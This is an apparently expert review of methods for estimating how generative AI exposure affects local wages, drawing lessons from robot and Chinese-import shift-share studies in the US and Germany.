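Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* applies Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to local employment data. The most exposed places are large, high-wage cities with many office jobs, such as San Jose, San Francisco, New York and Washington. In San Jose, 43% of workers could see generative AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. Toledo, Ohio, and Fort Wayne, Indiana, also have low exposure.

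AI exposure follows nearly the reverse geographic pattern from robots and other earlier automation, which mostly affected less-educated communities in places like the industrial Midwest and the South. Exposure also differs only modestly between places, averaging 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% elsewhere.

The new map also makes comparisons harder because highly exposed places differ from the rest of the country in much more than their exposure to AI. Bove (2026), in *AI is primarily a blue state problem*, reports a Brookings finding that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024. Such places may also have different minimum wages, housing costs and numbers of technology jobs, all of which can affect pay.

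### Measuring local use directly

In May 2026, Microsoft released estimates of AI use for every US county. In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with anonymized records, mostly from desktop and laptop computers, of whether people use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and similar services. They locate users by internet address, adjust for access to computers and broadband, and scale the results to match a national estimate that about 31% of people aged 15 to 64 use AI.

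Many counties have too few users for a reliable figure. For these, a statistical model relies more on neighboring counties, the state, residents' ages and how urban the county is. New York County's estimate comes largely from its own data, while the estimate for a rural county with 635 people comes almost entirely from these other factors.

By these estimates, 32.9% of working-age people in metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 16.2% in rural ones. This gap is far wider than the gap in exposure, so a study that used only job scores could greatly understate the difference in AI use between metropolitan and rural counties. Maryland has the highest use of any state, at 36.3%, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026).

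The top counties, however, are college towns. Fortune (2026) reports that Williamsburg, Virginia, home of the College of William & Mary, leads with 73.7%. Much of that use probably comes from students doing coursework, which has little to do with local wages. The estimates cover all use, not just use at work, so a researcher studying pay should at least check whether the results change without college towns.

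The model assumes that neighboring counties have similar AI use, so its estimate for a small county may partly reflect use in the county next door. This is a problem for research on spillovers, because testing whether AI use in one county affects wages in the next requires separate measures of the two. The model also uses age and urbanization to estimate AI use, so comparing high-use and low-use counties partly means comparing young cities with older rural areas.

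Misra and colleagues tested the model by leaving out one state at a time and predicting its counties from the rest of the country. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full model's estimates, which shows that the model is consistent. No independent county data exist to check whether the estimates are right.

Even in perfect usage data, high AI use could coincide with rising wages that AI didn't cause, because thriving firms may be quicker both to buy AI and to raise pay. A score based on the jobs a place had before ChatGPT avoids this problem, because later business decisions can't change it.

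### What errors do to a wage estimate

Random errors in an exposure score make the effect of exposure on wages look smaller than it is. Some exposed occupations get low scores and some unexposed ones get high scores, which shrinks the difference in pay between high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. If the errors vary as much as true exposure does, the estimated effect is half the real one.

Errors in chat data are not purely random, because they tend to be largest for occupations such as programming that use AI heavily. Yin and Ogut give a formula that covers both cases:

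estimated effect = true effect × λκ / (λ²κ + 1)

Here λ is how much the score rises when true exposure rises by one point, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the noise. Suppose ten more points of true exposure lower wages by 2%:

| Type of error | λ | κ | Estimated effect of ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 1 | 1 | −1.0% |
| Score exaggerates differences | 2 | 1 | −0.8% |
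| Score understates differences, with little noise | 0.5 | 16 | −3.2% |

An error in an exposure score can make the effect on wages look larger or smaller than it is. Researchers often divide the score by its standard deviation, which removes any stretching or squeezing of the scale but leaves the noise. Dividing also doesn't help if the errors are related to something else that affects wages, such as a boom in technology hiring.

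Errors in measuring exposure can make a spillover appear where none exists. Suppose clerks in San Jose have a true exposure of 0.7 because their employers use more software, while clerks in Las Vegas have 0.5. A national score gives both groups 0.6. If each 0.1 of exposure lowers pay by 1%, wages fall by 7% in San Jose and 5% in Las Vegas. A researcher comparing clerks with the same score would see wages fall 2 percentage points more in San Jose, the city with more exposed jobs, and could easily mistake the difference for a spillover from other workers. Barbers are a safer test than clerks because their own exposure is low in both cities.

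### Replacement or assistance

A high exposure score doesn't show whether AI will replace workers or help them. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks only by how much time AI could save. If AI halves the time an insurer's 100 clerks need for tasks that take up half their day, the insurer could handle the same number of claims with 75 clerks, or keep all 100 and handle a third more claims. The outcome depends on how many more claims there are to process, what the software costs and whether the remaining work takes more skill, none of which the score measures.

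Observed exposure partly separates the two by giving less weight to chats in which Claude assists someone. But how a person uses a chatbot does not reliably predict what their employer will do next. An insurance clerk who uses Claude to draft letters and then edits them counts as assisted, even if the time saved lets the insurer leave the next two vacancies unfilled. Yin and Ogut make the related point that chat logs show more directly how AI helps its users than how it replaces workers, who may disappear from the data.

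Exposure is also a poor guide to what happens to people who lose their jobs. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, count 37.1 million highly exposed US workers. About 26.5 million are in jobs whose workers are, on average, well placed to change jobs, while 6.1 million have little capacity to adapt. Spillovers could differ between these groups even at the same exposure, because workers who can move into many occupations spread the extra competition across them, while those with few options may all apply for the same local jobs.

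## Estimating local wage effects: the robot studies

Many economists who study automation and local wages follow a procedure first applied to industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 US commuting zones between 1990 and 2007 and found that wages did worse in zones whose industries tended to install robots. Others have since repeated the analysis for Germany and for later years in the United States, with quite different results.

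### Predicting where the robots went

The International Federation of Robotics defines an industrial robot as a machine that runs automatically, can be reprogrammed and can do several kinds of task, such as welding, painting or packing. Cranes and elevators don't count. The federation's surveys of robot suppliers give the number of robots by country and industry, but not by town. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each commuting zone's robots from its mix of industries:

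place exposure = sum of (industry's share of local jobs × industry's adjusted penetration of robots)

Economists call this a shift-share measure. The shifts are industry-wide changes, here the arrival of robots, and the shares are each industry's share of local jobs. The formula assumes that robots spread evenly within an industry, so it assigns a car plant in Ohio as many robots per worker as one in Tennessee.

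Adjusted penetration is the number of robots an industry added per thousand workers, minus the number it would have added just by growing:

adjusted penetration = new robots per thousand workers − (output growth × initial robots per thousand workers)

Suppose an industry starts with 100,000 workers and 1,000 robots. It then increases its output by 50% and adds 2,500 robots, or 25 per thousand workers. Growth alone would have required 500 of those robots, or 5 per thousand, because a factory that builds a second identical production line needs more robots and more people. The other 20 per thousand reflect robots taking over work that people used to do. In practice, subtracting the robots due to growth made little difference, because most industries had few robots in 1993.

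Now take a town where 10% of jobs are in that industry and another 10% are in one that gained 5 robots per thousand workers:

| Industry | Share of local jobs | Adjusted penetration | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts | 10% | 20 | 2.0 |
| Plastics | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.5 |

The town's exposure is 2.5 robots per thousand workers.

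For their main measure, Acemoglu and Restrepo used job shares from 1970, before robots could have changed them. Shares from a later year might also reflect a temporary peak in an industry. If a town's car plant had an unusually good year in 1990, employment there would probably have fallen afterward anyway, and the estimate would include that fall in the effect of robots. However, some towns had changed industries by 1990, so using 1970 shares makes their scores less accurate. The estimates remain negative with 1990 shares.

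### Why the instrument comes from Europe

US companies may buy robots for reasons that also affect wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of carmakers that automate because unions have pushed up pay. A recession in Detroit could reduce both wages and robot purchases there. A simple comparison of robots and wages would mix the effect of the robots with the effects of whatever influenced companies' decisions to buy them.

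To avoid this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used an instrument, a source of variation in exposure that is assumed to affect wages only through that exposure. They recalculated every commuting zone's exposure using the average growth of robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. A union dispute in Detroit doesn't make Italian factories buy robots, so when the same industry automates in both places, better technology is a likely cause. These five countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, partly because their populations were aging faster and their factories were short of middle-aged workers. Germany was left out because it was so far ahead that its adoption might be a poor guide to American adoption.

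The instrument can't correct for a shock that hits the same industry in every rich country. If foreign competition had hurt carmakers everywhere, and they had responded by cutting pay and buying robots, European data would show the same misleading pattern as American data.

### From exposure to wages

The regression relates each place's change in wages to its exposure:

change in wages = β × exposure + effects of the controls + everything else

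Here β is the wage change associated with one more robot per thousand workers. Using changes instead of levels removes permanent differences between places, such as New York's high pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured wage changes within 250 demographic groups in each commuting zone to reduce composition bias.

Their controls include age, education, race, Chinese imports, routine jobs and the share of workers in manufacturing. The manufacturing share is especially important because the regression would otherwise largely compare factory towns with office towns. Including it makes the comparison closer to one between a town that makes car parts and a town that makes furniture. Leaving out the share of jobs in textiles, paper and printing, which were declining for other reasons, makes the estimated effect on employment about 30% smaller.

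The estimate takes three steps:

1. One more robot per thousand workers, measured with European data, goes with 1.15 more when measured with US data.
2. The same increase in the European measure goes with a 0.88% relative fall in hourly wages.
3. Dividing the second number by the first gives a fall of 0.88% ÷ 1.15, or 0.77%, for each additional US robot per thousand workers.

The first step relies partly on extrapolation, because the federation has US robot counts by industry only from 2004. Acemoglu and Restrepo scaled up the 2004–2007 growth to cover the whole period. They got nearly the same result when they filled in the missing years another way.

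For the town with an exposure of 2.5, the predicted wage change is 2.5 × −0.77%, or −1.9%, relative to a place with no exposure. That is just under 40 cents an hour less for a worker who would have earned $20 an hour. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2% to −2.6%.

One more robot per thousand workers also lowered the share of people with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points. The United States added roughly that many robots between 1993 and 2007, about 120,000, so the estimate implies 756,000 fewer jobs, or about six per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo had estimated a similar local loss, 5.6 jobs per robot, in their 2017 working paper.

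The size of the wage effect depends more on the years studied. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the relative fall in wages grew from 0.77% to 1.13% per robot per thousand workers, while the fall in the employment rate shrank from 0.39 to 0.25 points. They suggest that wages kept adjusting and that some of the lost jobs came back as a result. For 2000–2014, the wage estimate is −1.6%. All these estimates are negative, but they vary too much for researchers to apply the 0.77% figure to any period.

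### Job losses outside the factories

Industrial robots are used mostly in factories, so a fall in other local employment is a sign of spillovers. Acemoglu and Restrepo found losses in construction, retail and personal services. In the comparison based on the European measure, the employment rate fell by 0.45 percentage points, of which manufacturing accounts for only 0.16, so the area lost almost two other jobs for every factory job lost.

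The results for different groups of workers are consistent with this. Employment fell for women as well as men, and women's losses were mainly outside manufacturing. Even workers with a master's degree or doctorate didn't gain, perhaps because local services needed fewer of them. House prices and rents also fell in exposed areas, as one would expect if local incomes had dropped.

These are strong signs of a spillover, but they don't measure its effect on pay. The 0.77% is an average over all workers, including the factory workers whose tasks robots took over. Acemoglu and Restrepo did not publish a separate wage estimate for barbers or builders. Two jobs lost elsewhere for each one lost in a factory is also a large ratio, so something else may have been hurting the same places.

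### Earlier trends and rival causes

If exposed places were already declining, they would have done badly with or without robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore checked whether exposure to robots after 1993 was related to wage changes between 1970 and 1990. Wages had grown slightly faster in the places that later became more exposed, by 0.15% for each robot per thousand workers added later, and the difference could easily be chance. The test can't rule out an earlier decline of up to about 0.3%, but it does rule out one as large as the later fall of 0.88%.

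They also considered other possible causes of lower wages in the same places. Within manufacturing, the industries that added the most robots tended to face less new competition from China, so Chinese imports are unlikely to explain the result. Controlling for investment in computers and other equipment changed the estimates little. If anything, places more exposed to those investments tended to do better, which fits the idea that robots replace workers in a way most equipment does not.

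The industries that installed more robots employed fewer people but increased their value added, and the share of it that went to workers fell. Weak demand for their products can't easily explain that combination, because an industry in decline usually produces less as well as employing fewer people.

None of these checks rules out a shock that hit the most robot-intensive industries after 1990 while their output kept growing. Such a shock is more likely to distort the estimates because much of the variation in exposure to robots comes from one industry, carmaking.

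### The same method in Germany

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same approach to 402 German local labor markets between 1994 and 2014. They used robot growth in seven other European countries as the instrument and took data on jobs and pay from social security records.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 |
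| Jobs per additional robot | About −6 | +0.3 |
| Manufacturing jobs per robot | About −2 | −1.7 |
| Other jobs per robot | About −4 | +2.0 |
| Wages, per additional robot per thousand workers | −0.77% | −0.04% |

The US split between manufacturing and other jobs is approximate, since it applies the proportions from the previous estimates to a total of six.

Robots reduced factory employment in both countries, but the rest of the local economy shrank in the United States and grew in Germany. Most of the German growth was in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security, with almost no change in hotels, restaurants and hairdressers. This suggests that German manufacturers bought more from local suppliers as they automated, and that households did not cut their spending much.

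Dauth and colleagues also estimated wages by sector, which comes closer to measuring a wage spillover than the US results do. For each additional robot per thousand workers, pay fell by 0.11% in manufacturing and rose by 0.09% elsewhere. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the same is true of the job losses in manufacturing and the gains in services, once the margin of error allows for places with similar industries experiencing similar economic shocks. The overall wage estimate is more informative because, at −0.04% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10% to +0.02%, it rules out an effect close to the American one. It implies that wages in a German town with an exposure of 2.5 would fall by about 0.1%, compared with 1.9% under the US estimate.

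German counties are smaller than US commuting zones, so some effects might have spread across county lines and been missed in the comparison. Dauth and colleagues repeated the employment analysis with larger areas, including 141 commuting zones, and found the same pattern, though the estimates were less precise.

### Who lost in Germany

An average effect near zero can include large gains and losses. In places more exposed to robots, existing manufacturing workers were more likely to stay with their original employer, often in a different occupation. Just over half of the decline in factory employment came from young people who never got a factory job. More of them started out in services, and more went to university.

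Dauth and colleagues also avoided composition bias by following the same people, about 720,000 workers who were in manufacturing in 1994, over the next 20 years. They compared workers in industries at the 75th percentile of robot growth with workers at the 25th percentile. The more exposed workers earned more from their original employers, by 43% of one year's pay, but less from all other employers, by 52% of one year's pay. Their net loss over the 20 years was about 9% of one year's pay, or less than half a percent a year, and could be due to chance. Machine operators lost about 41% of one year's pay.

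These records can't show what happened to people who would have entered manufacturing but didn't. Because young people absorbed much of the adjustment, a study that followed only existing workers could miss much of the harm.

### Why the two countries may differ

German employers find it harder to dismiss people, and works councils, which represent employees inside a company, can negotiate alternatives to layoffs. Workers who keep their jobs keep spending, so local shops and restaurants lose fewer customers. Dauth and colleagues found that robots didn't set off mass layoffs in Germany. Robots increased the retention of existing workers about twice as much in areas with strong unions as in areas with weak ones, and fewer manufacturing jobs disappeared in the strongly unionized areas. But the estimated difference in job losses is imprecise, and those areas may have differed in other ways.

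Exports probably helped too. When automation makes German cars cheaper, manufacturers can sell more of them abroad, and the extra production creates work for their suppliers. In the German data, the growth in service jobs came mainly from places exposed to robots in carmaking. Germany also makes many robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that its exports of robotics equipment per worker are more than six times those of the United States. Some of the money spent on robots may therefore have supported German jobs, though neither study tests that explanation.

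Germany also had more robots per thousand workers, with 7.6 according to Equitable Growth's *The rise of robots in the German labour market*, while the United States had about 1.4 in the late 2000s. If the first robots in a factory replace more people than later ones, the effect per robot would be smaller in Germany even if both countries had the same labor laws.

Differences in method could also explain part of the gap. The German study covers later years and controls for the local shares of nine industry groups, a more detailed set than the American study uses. Two countries are too few to tell how much each difference matters. Labor laws and exports seem to me the most likely explanations, because they fit the unusual German finding that other local jobs grew.

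### Later years and other countries

The US results also change over time. Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, studied the same 722 commuting zones from 2005 to 2016 in five-year intervals. Robots lowered employment and wages in the earlier intervals and raised both in the later ones. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, summarized the later job gains in *Each Industrial Robot Installed in Recent Years Created Between 13 and 16 Jobs* (2023). In a working paper with the same title as their article, Chung and Lee (2020) also reported spillovers to industries outside manufacturing and linked the change over time to the spread of robots designed to work alongside people.

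A swing from six jobs lost to at least 13 gained is hard to attribute to better robots alone. The change came mainly from the car industry, which collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and then recovered. An interval that starts just after the crash would show employment rising quickly in car towns, which also have the most robots. Short intervals therefore make it more likely that the recovery is mistaken for an effect of robots. Long-period estimates are less prone to this mistake, but they can average early losses and later gains into a single number.

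Robots can also affect workers in another country, which a study confined to US commuting zones would miss. Faber (2019), in *Robots and reshoring*, measured how exposed Mexican labor markets were to robots in the United States, assuming that an industry's robots competed with Mexican workers in proportion to its initial share of imports from Mexico. In the exposed Mexican areas, US robots reduced employment, exports to the United States and the number of exporting factories. Employment also fell among managers and professionals in services, who don't do the work that the robots took over.

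### What carries over to AI

The basic design works for AI if researchers measure exposure by occupation instead of industry. They can then compare wage changes between places with higher and lower AI exposure. As in the robot studies, they can also check for earlier trends and rival causes, and look for job losses in businesses that AI doesn't directly affect.

AI is much harder to count than robots. A robot does a limited amount of work in one factory, while a single AI model can serve one insurance clerk or a million, so there is no obvious AI equivalent of "six jobs per robot." Most studies can report only the wage change for a given increase in an exposure score, and researchers who use different scores can't directly compare the sizes of their estimates. The adjustment for output growth has no simple counterpart either, because a score of what AI could do doesn't measure how much of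 it an industry has installed.

Studies of AI also lack a good equivalent of the five European countries. Generative AI reached most rich countries at about the same time, so none of them had a decade's lead over the United States. A researcher could still use AI adoption by occupation in Denmark or Germany as an instrument for adoption in the United States. That would filter out purely American events, such as a change in US tax law, but not the rise in interest rates after the pandemic, which affected employers in all three countries.

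Robots were concentrated in a few industries, and therefore in a few places. The most exposed commuting zones, such as Detroit, gained about nine more robots per thousand workers than the least exposed, although the national increase was only about one. AI exposure varies much less from place to place, which makes any effect harder to detect. If the spread of exposure halves and nothing else changes, the margin of error doubles, and a researcher needs four times as many places to get the same precision. But AI affects many occupations, so a crisis in one industry is less likely to distort the result.

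AI has also had less time to affect local wages. The main US and German robot estimates cover 17 and 20 years, and the estimated US wage effect grew when Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014. ChatGPT had been available for only four years in November 2026, so a small effect on local wages so far would be weak evidence of the effect after ten years.

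## Estimating local wage effects: the import-competition studies

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment outside the factories, but they published no separate wage estimate for workers there. Research on Chinese imports includes such an estimate. Imports move work to a factory abroad instead of to a machine, but the first consequences for a town that makes furniture are much the same. The import surge also began early enough for researchers to follow towns and workers for almost twenty years.

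### Imports per worker

Between 1991 and 2007, annual US imports from China grew from $26 billion to $330 billion, adjusted for inflation. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared how 722 commuting zones fared between 1990 and 2007. They assigned each zone part of the growth in every industry's imports, according to its share of that industry's US jobs, and divided the total by the number of local workers:

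place exposure = sum of (place's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in the industry's imports) ÷ local workers

Suppose furniture imports grow by $10 billion, and a town of 50,000 workers has 1% of the country's furniture jobs. The town's share of that growth is $100 million, or $2,000 per worker. The imported furniture is sold all over the country, so this figure is a proxy for the competition the town's factories face.

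This is a shift-share measure like the one for robots. Autor and colleagues likewise controlled for the share of local jobs in manufacturing. A town that made toys or furniture faced far more Chinese competition than one whose products China rarely exported. Among large commuting zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando were the least.

Imports can also grow because Americans want more of a product. If demand for electronics booms, imports and US factory jobs may rise together, which hides the harm from competition. Autor and colleagues therefore instrumented for the growth of US imports from China with the growth of imports from China in Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If an industry's imports from China grew in all these countries, its Chinese producers were probably becoming more competitive.

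In the simple comparison, each extra $1,000 of imports per worker was associated with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing. Using the instrument raised the estimated fall to 0.60 points. About a quarter of the difference comes from errors in measuring local employment, and the rest comes from correcting for US demand.

A boom in demand across all the rich countries would still distort the estimate. Electronics are the most likely source, and leaving out computers raised the estimated loss to 0.68 points. The estimated effect of trade would also include some of automation's effect if new machines had weakened the same industries in every rich country and helped Chinese competitors enter. Autor and colleagues argue that China's own reforms and rapid productivity growth are a better explanation, but they concede that they can't rule out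 automation.

### Lower pay outside the factories

Each additional $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowered average weekly pay by 0.76% relative to less exposed places. (The resemblance to the 0.77% for robots is a coincidence, since the units are different.) In the town with $2,000 of exposure, someone who would have earned $1,000 a week earned about $15 less. But pay fell in an unexpected place:

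| Effect of $1,000 more imports per worker | Manufacturing | All other work |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | −4.2% | −0.3% |
| Average weekly pay | +0.15% | −0.76% |
| 95% confidence interval for pay | −0.8% to +1.1% | −1.3% to −0.3% |

Nurses, cashiers and builders don't compete with Chinese factories, so the fall in their pay points to a spillover. Autor and colleagues suggest two causes. Former factory workers looked for jobs in other sectors, and households had less to spend on local services. The first would raise employment outside manufacturing and the second would lower it, so together they could explain why pay fell while the number of jobs barely changed, but the estimates can't separate their effects.

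Composition bias is a possible alternative explanation, since many poorly paid people may have joined the service sector, lowering its average pay. Pay fell by similar amounts for workers with some college education (0.74%) and those without (0.82%), so a shift between those groups can't explain the fall, though a shift within them might explain part of it. The figures are for weekly pay, so shorter hours may also account for some of the fall.

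The flat average wage in manufacturing is weak evidence that factory workers' pay didn't fall. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall as large as the one outside manufacturing, and the average covers only people who still had factory jobs. If the missing 4.2% of workers would have earned 20% less than the average, their absence would raise average pay by about 0.9%, enough to hide a 0.76% fall. Some of those who lost work never returned to the wage data. Autor and colleagues estimate that about one in ten went onto federal disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. Factories may also have responded to competition by becoming more productive, which would have supported pay.

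Factory pay rose by 0.15% and other pay fell by 0.76%, so a researcher who compared factory workers with other workers in the same town would have wrongly concluded that Chinese imports had raised factory pay by 0.9%.

### Two decades later

Import competition leveled off around 2010, which gave researchers time to see whether exposed places recovered. *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016), a review of the earlier evidence, concluded that local wages stayed depressed for at least a decade after the import surge began. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) reported that employment rates and income per person were still lower in exposed zones in 2019. Low-wage workers had larger earnings losses.

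Income per person is a broader measure than wages. It includes government benefits and investment income, and it falls when fewer people work, even if nobody's pay changes. But it doesn't account for savings from cheaper goods. When Autor and colleagues adjusted for these savings, using high estimates, a substantial share of commuting zones still seemed to have lost real income. Those zones had 6.3% of the US population, according to SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary by a Stanford research center. Most Americans therefore lived in places that came out even or ahead.

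### The places recovered, but with different workers

A town can recover because its workers find new jobs or because new workers arrive, and data on places alone can't distinguish the two. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, linked employers' pay records from 43 states to census and tax data and followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. They report the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, a common yardstick for a typical difference between places:

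| Change since 2000, per 1,000 working-age residents in 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −8 | −14 |
| Other jobs | +5 | +35 |
| All jobs | −3 | +21 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 points | −1.0 point |

By 2019 the exposed places had gained jobs relative to other places, yet a smaller share of their residents seemed to be working. Both can be true because their populations grew. Suppose a place has 1,000 working-age residents and 700 jobs, a 70% employment rate. If it gains 21 jobs and 45 residents, the rate falls to 69%. But the 2019 estimate for the employment rate is imprecise and could be due to chance.

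The net movement of people from local factories accounts for only two of the 35 jobs gained outside manufacturing. Most of the rest went to young people who had been under 18 in 2000 and to immigrants in their first recorded US job. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and many others were in shops and restaurants. Counting both gains and losses, 62% of the added jobs paid wages in the bottom third of US earnings in 2000, and only 6% paid wages in the top third.

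More than half of the decline in factory jobs came from fewer young people entering manufacturing. Dauth and colleagues found a similar pattern for robots in Germany.

People who already worked in manufacturing in 2000 fared differently from the places they lived in. By 2010, the employment rate of those in more exposed places was almost one percentage point lower than that of similar workers in less exposed places. Most of this gap had closed by 2019, though often because workers took jobs in lower-paying industries. The more exposed workers were also less likely to take a job in another commuting zone. According to the working-paper version of the study, they never fully recovered their lost earnings.

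In the later study, exposure made middle-earning workers who stayed in manufacturing in the same place less likely to move up into the top third of earners. This supports the view that average factory wages stayed flat in the 2013 study partly because of which workers kept their jobs. The support is indirect, because the later study covers different years and reports bands of annual earnings instead of average wages.

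An area's average wage can stay the same even when some workers lose pay. If a factory worker's weekly pay drops from $900 to $700 when he moves to a warehouse job, and a newly arrived nurse earns $1,100, the average of the two is still $900.

Even this study covers spillovers incompletely, because its most detailed work histories are for people who started in manufacturing. Those histories can't be used to estimate how much a barber who was already cutting hair in an exposed town in 2000 went on to lose.

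### Suppliers and customers

Competition also affects firms that sell to the exposed industry. Suppose furniture makers lose $100 million in sales and spend 30 cents of every dollar of sales on wood, fabric and other inputs. Their suppliers lose $30 million. If those suppliers and everyone further up the chain spend 20 cents per dollar on inputs of their own, the losses to suppliers add up to:

$30 million ÷ (1 − 0.2) = $37.5 million

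The sawmill may face no Chinese competition and may be in another state, so a measure based only on its own industry would treat it as unaffected.

NBER's *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag* reports that US manufacturing employment fell from 17.2 million in 1999 to 11.4 million in 2011, and that direct competition from China explains about 10% of the loss. That is roughly 580,000 jobs. In *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) also included suppliers and other effects across the economy, and estimated a net loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs. The effects were larger still when they compared local labor markets, as one would expect if lost spending hurts nearby businesses.

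Import competition should hurt an industry's suppliers but help its business customers. A US furniture maker that buys hinges from China, for example, saves money when hinges get cheaper and may hire more people. Acemoglu and colleagues found clear job losses among suppliers but no clear effect in either direction among customers.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examining the Effects of Trading with China on Local Labor Markets*, found instead that trade with China raised local employment and real wages overall. Most of the gain came from service businesses and others outside manufacturing that used cheaper inputs. They got this result after changing the measure of how much an industry gains as a customer. They counted only imports that businesses use as inputs, such as hinges and computer chips, while earlier work had used total imports, which include finished goods such as toys.

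According to SCCEI's *The Implications of Trade with China on U.S. Labor and Wages*, employment fell by nearly 2% a year in firms that competed with China or supplied firms that did. Gains among users of Chinese inputs more than offset this loss, for a net increase of 1.27% a year, and real wages rose for 75% of workers.

Wang and colleagues are right that a study that looks only at losers will miss gains, and their measure of who uses Chinese inputs is more sensible than total imports. The size of their estimate is harder to believe. An increase of 1.27% a year would add more than 13% to employment over a decade. The United States had slightly fewer payroll jobs in 2010 than in 2000, so something else would have had to eliminate even more jobs than that increase added.

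Other evidence on imported inputs is also less favorable. Autor and colleagues' 2013 study subtracted them from its exposure measure and got similar results. That adjustment stops counting inputs as competition but doesn't count the benefit to firms that use them. The 2025 study cites research by Kiyota and coauthors that found sizable job gains from imported inputs in Germany, but not in the United States, Britain or France. None of this directly tests Wang and colleagues' method, so the size of the gain to US customers remains unsettled.

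The findings conflict less on real wages than on jobs. If 75% of workers gained, up to a quarter did not, which is consistent with the heavy local losses that Autor and colleagues describe.

### When a factory becomes an office

Some manufacturing jobs disappeared from the statistics because their factories switched to other work. A company might stop making chips in California but keep designing them in the same building, which would then count as a research center. Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) traced such changes in confidential census data in *The China Shock Revisited*. They found that about 40% of the manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese competition were at sites that stayed open and switched mainly to research, management, wholesale or similar work.

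Service jobs replaced lost factory jobs mostly on the West Coast and in large cities, where many workers had college degrees. Few did in much of the Midwest and the South. Nearly all the growth in service jobs was at sites that paid well for their industry, according to a summary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A national average would combine San Francisco's new research jobs with the losses in a North Carolina furniture town.

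In the 2025 study, Autor and colleagues reply that few of the original factory workers benefited. If a plant had become a research center and kept its staff, their data would show those workers moving from manufacturing to services, but such moves were rare. The researchers infer that companies mostly filled the new jobs with other people.

That is a good answer to who got the jobs, but it doesn't contradict Bloom and colleagues' finding that the jobs existed. The two studies also cover different years, 1997–2007 and 2000–2019. Autor and colleagues left out the San Jose commuting zone because its growth in high-wage jobs was so unusual. Silicon Valley is one of the most likely places for a chip factory to have become a design office and kept some of its engineers, so leaving it out may make such conversions look rarer than they were.

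Reclassification can also distort wage data. When a site with well-paid engineers is reclassified from manufacturing to services, average pay can immediately rise in one sector and fall in the other. Researchers who use wages by industry need to check for this, especially since AI may also change what companies do.

### Lessons for studying AI

In places exposed to Chinese imports, a study ending in 2010, nine years after China joined the World Trade Organization, would have found fewer jobs, while one ending in 2019 would have found more. The equivalent point for AI, nine years after ChatGPT's release, is November 2031. AI may spread faster than Chinese imports did, but much of the adjustment to imports happened as older workers retired and younger ones chose different careers, and better software won't speed up the aging of the workforce.

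A good AI study would also follow everyone who was working in 2022, including barbers, hospital clerks and others whose own tasks AI barely affects, because their pay is the most direct evidence of a spillover. It would also need to follow people who left school after 2022, since newcomers accounted for much of the adjustment to imports. This is harder to do for AI than for imports because US pay records identify a worker's employer and industry but not their occupation. Industry is enough to measure exposure to imports, but exposure to AI depends on occupation. Researchers could take occupations from the American Community Survey, though only for the people who answered it.

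The dispute over inputs matters at least as much for AI, because nearly every business buys something that AI could make cheaper. If automated claims handling cuts premiums by 4%, a trucking company that spends 5% of its costs on insurance saves 0.2% of its total costs. That is too little to notice at one company, but a study that leaves out such customers will miss most of the productivity effect. Researchers can score each industry by how much it spends on services that AI makes cheaper, as Wang and colleagues did for Chinese inputs. They should keep this score separate from the industry's own exposure to AI, since a law firm may both lose clerical work to AI and save money on the services it buys.

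AI automation also differs from import competition in where the money goes. In the model behind the 2013 study, Chinese competition shrinks the local export sector partly because China spends less than it earns, so lost sales don't fully return as orders for US goods. When a US insurer replaces clerks with software from a US company, more of the money stays in the country, but it may go to San Jose instead of the town where the clerks worked. San Jose is also among the places most exposed to AI. Including it in the sample could make exposure appear to raise wages, and excluding it would leave out some of the gains, so researchers should report the results both ways.

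## Testing whether an estimate is causal and precise enough

The robot and import studies both found that exposed places did worse, but those places also differ from others in ways unrelated to robots or Chinese imports. A researcher has to explain why the differences in exposure are close to random and work out how much of the estimate could be due to chance. Economists used shift-share measures for decades before they worked out, from about 2018, how to do both. When they applied the new methods to the China study, the estimated loss of factory jobs shrank by more than half and the estimated fall in wages disappeared.

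### Random shares or random shocks

A shift-share measure can give a causal estimate if either the local job shares or the national changes, called shocks, are as good as random.

The argument from shares is that, without the robots or imports, wages would have followed the same trend in places with many jobs in an industry as in places with few, even if wage levels differed. Any difference-in-differences study relies on this assumption, and a shift-share measure in effect pools one difference-in-differences comparison for each industry.

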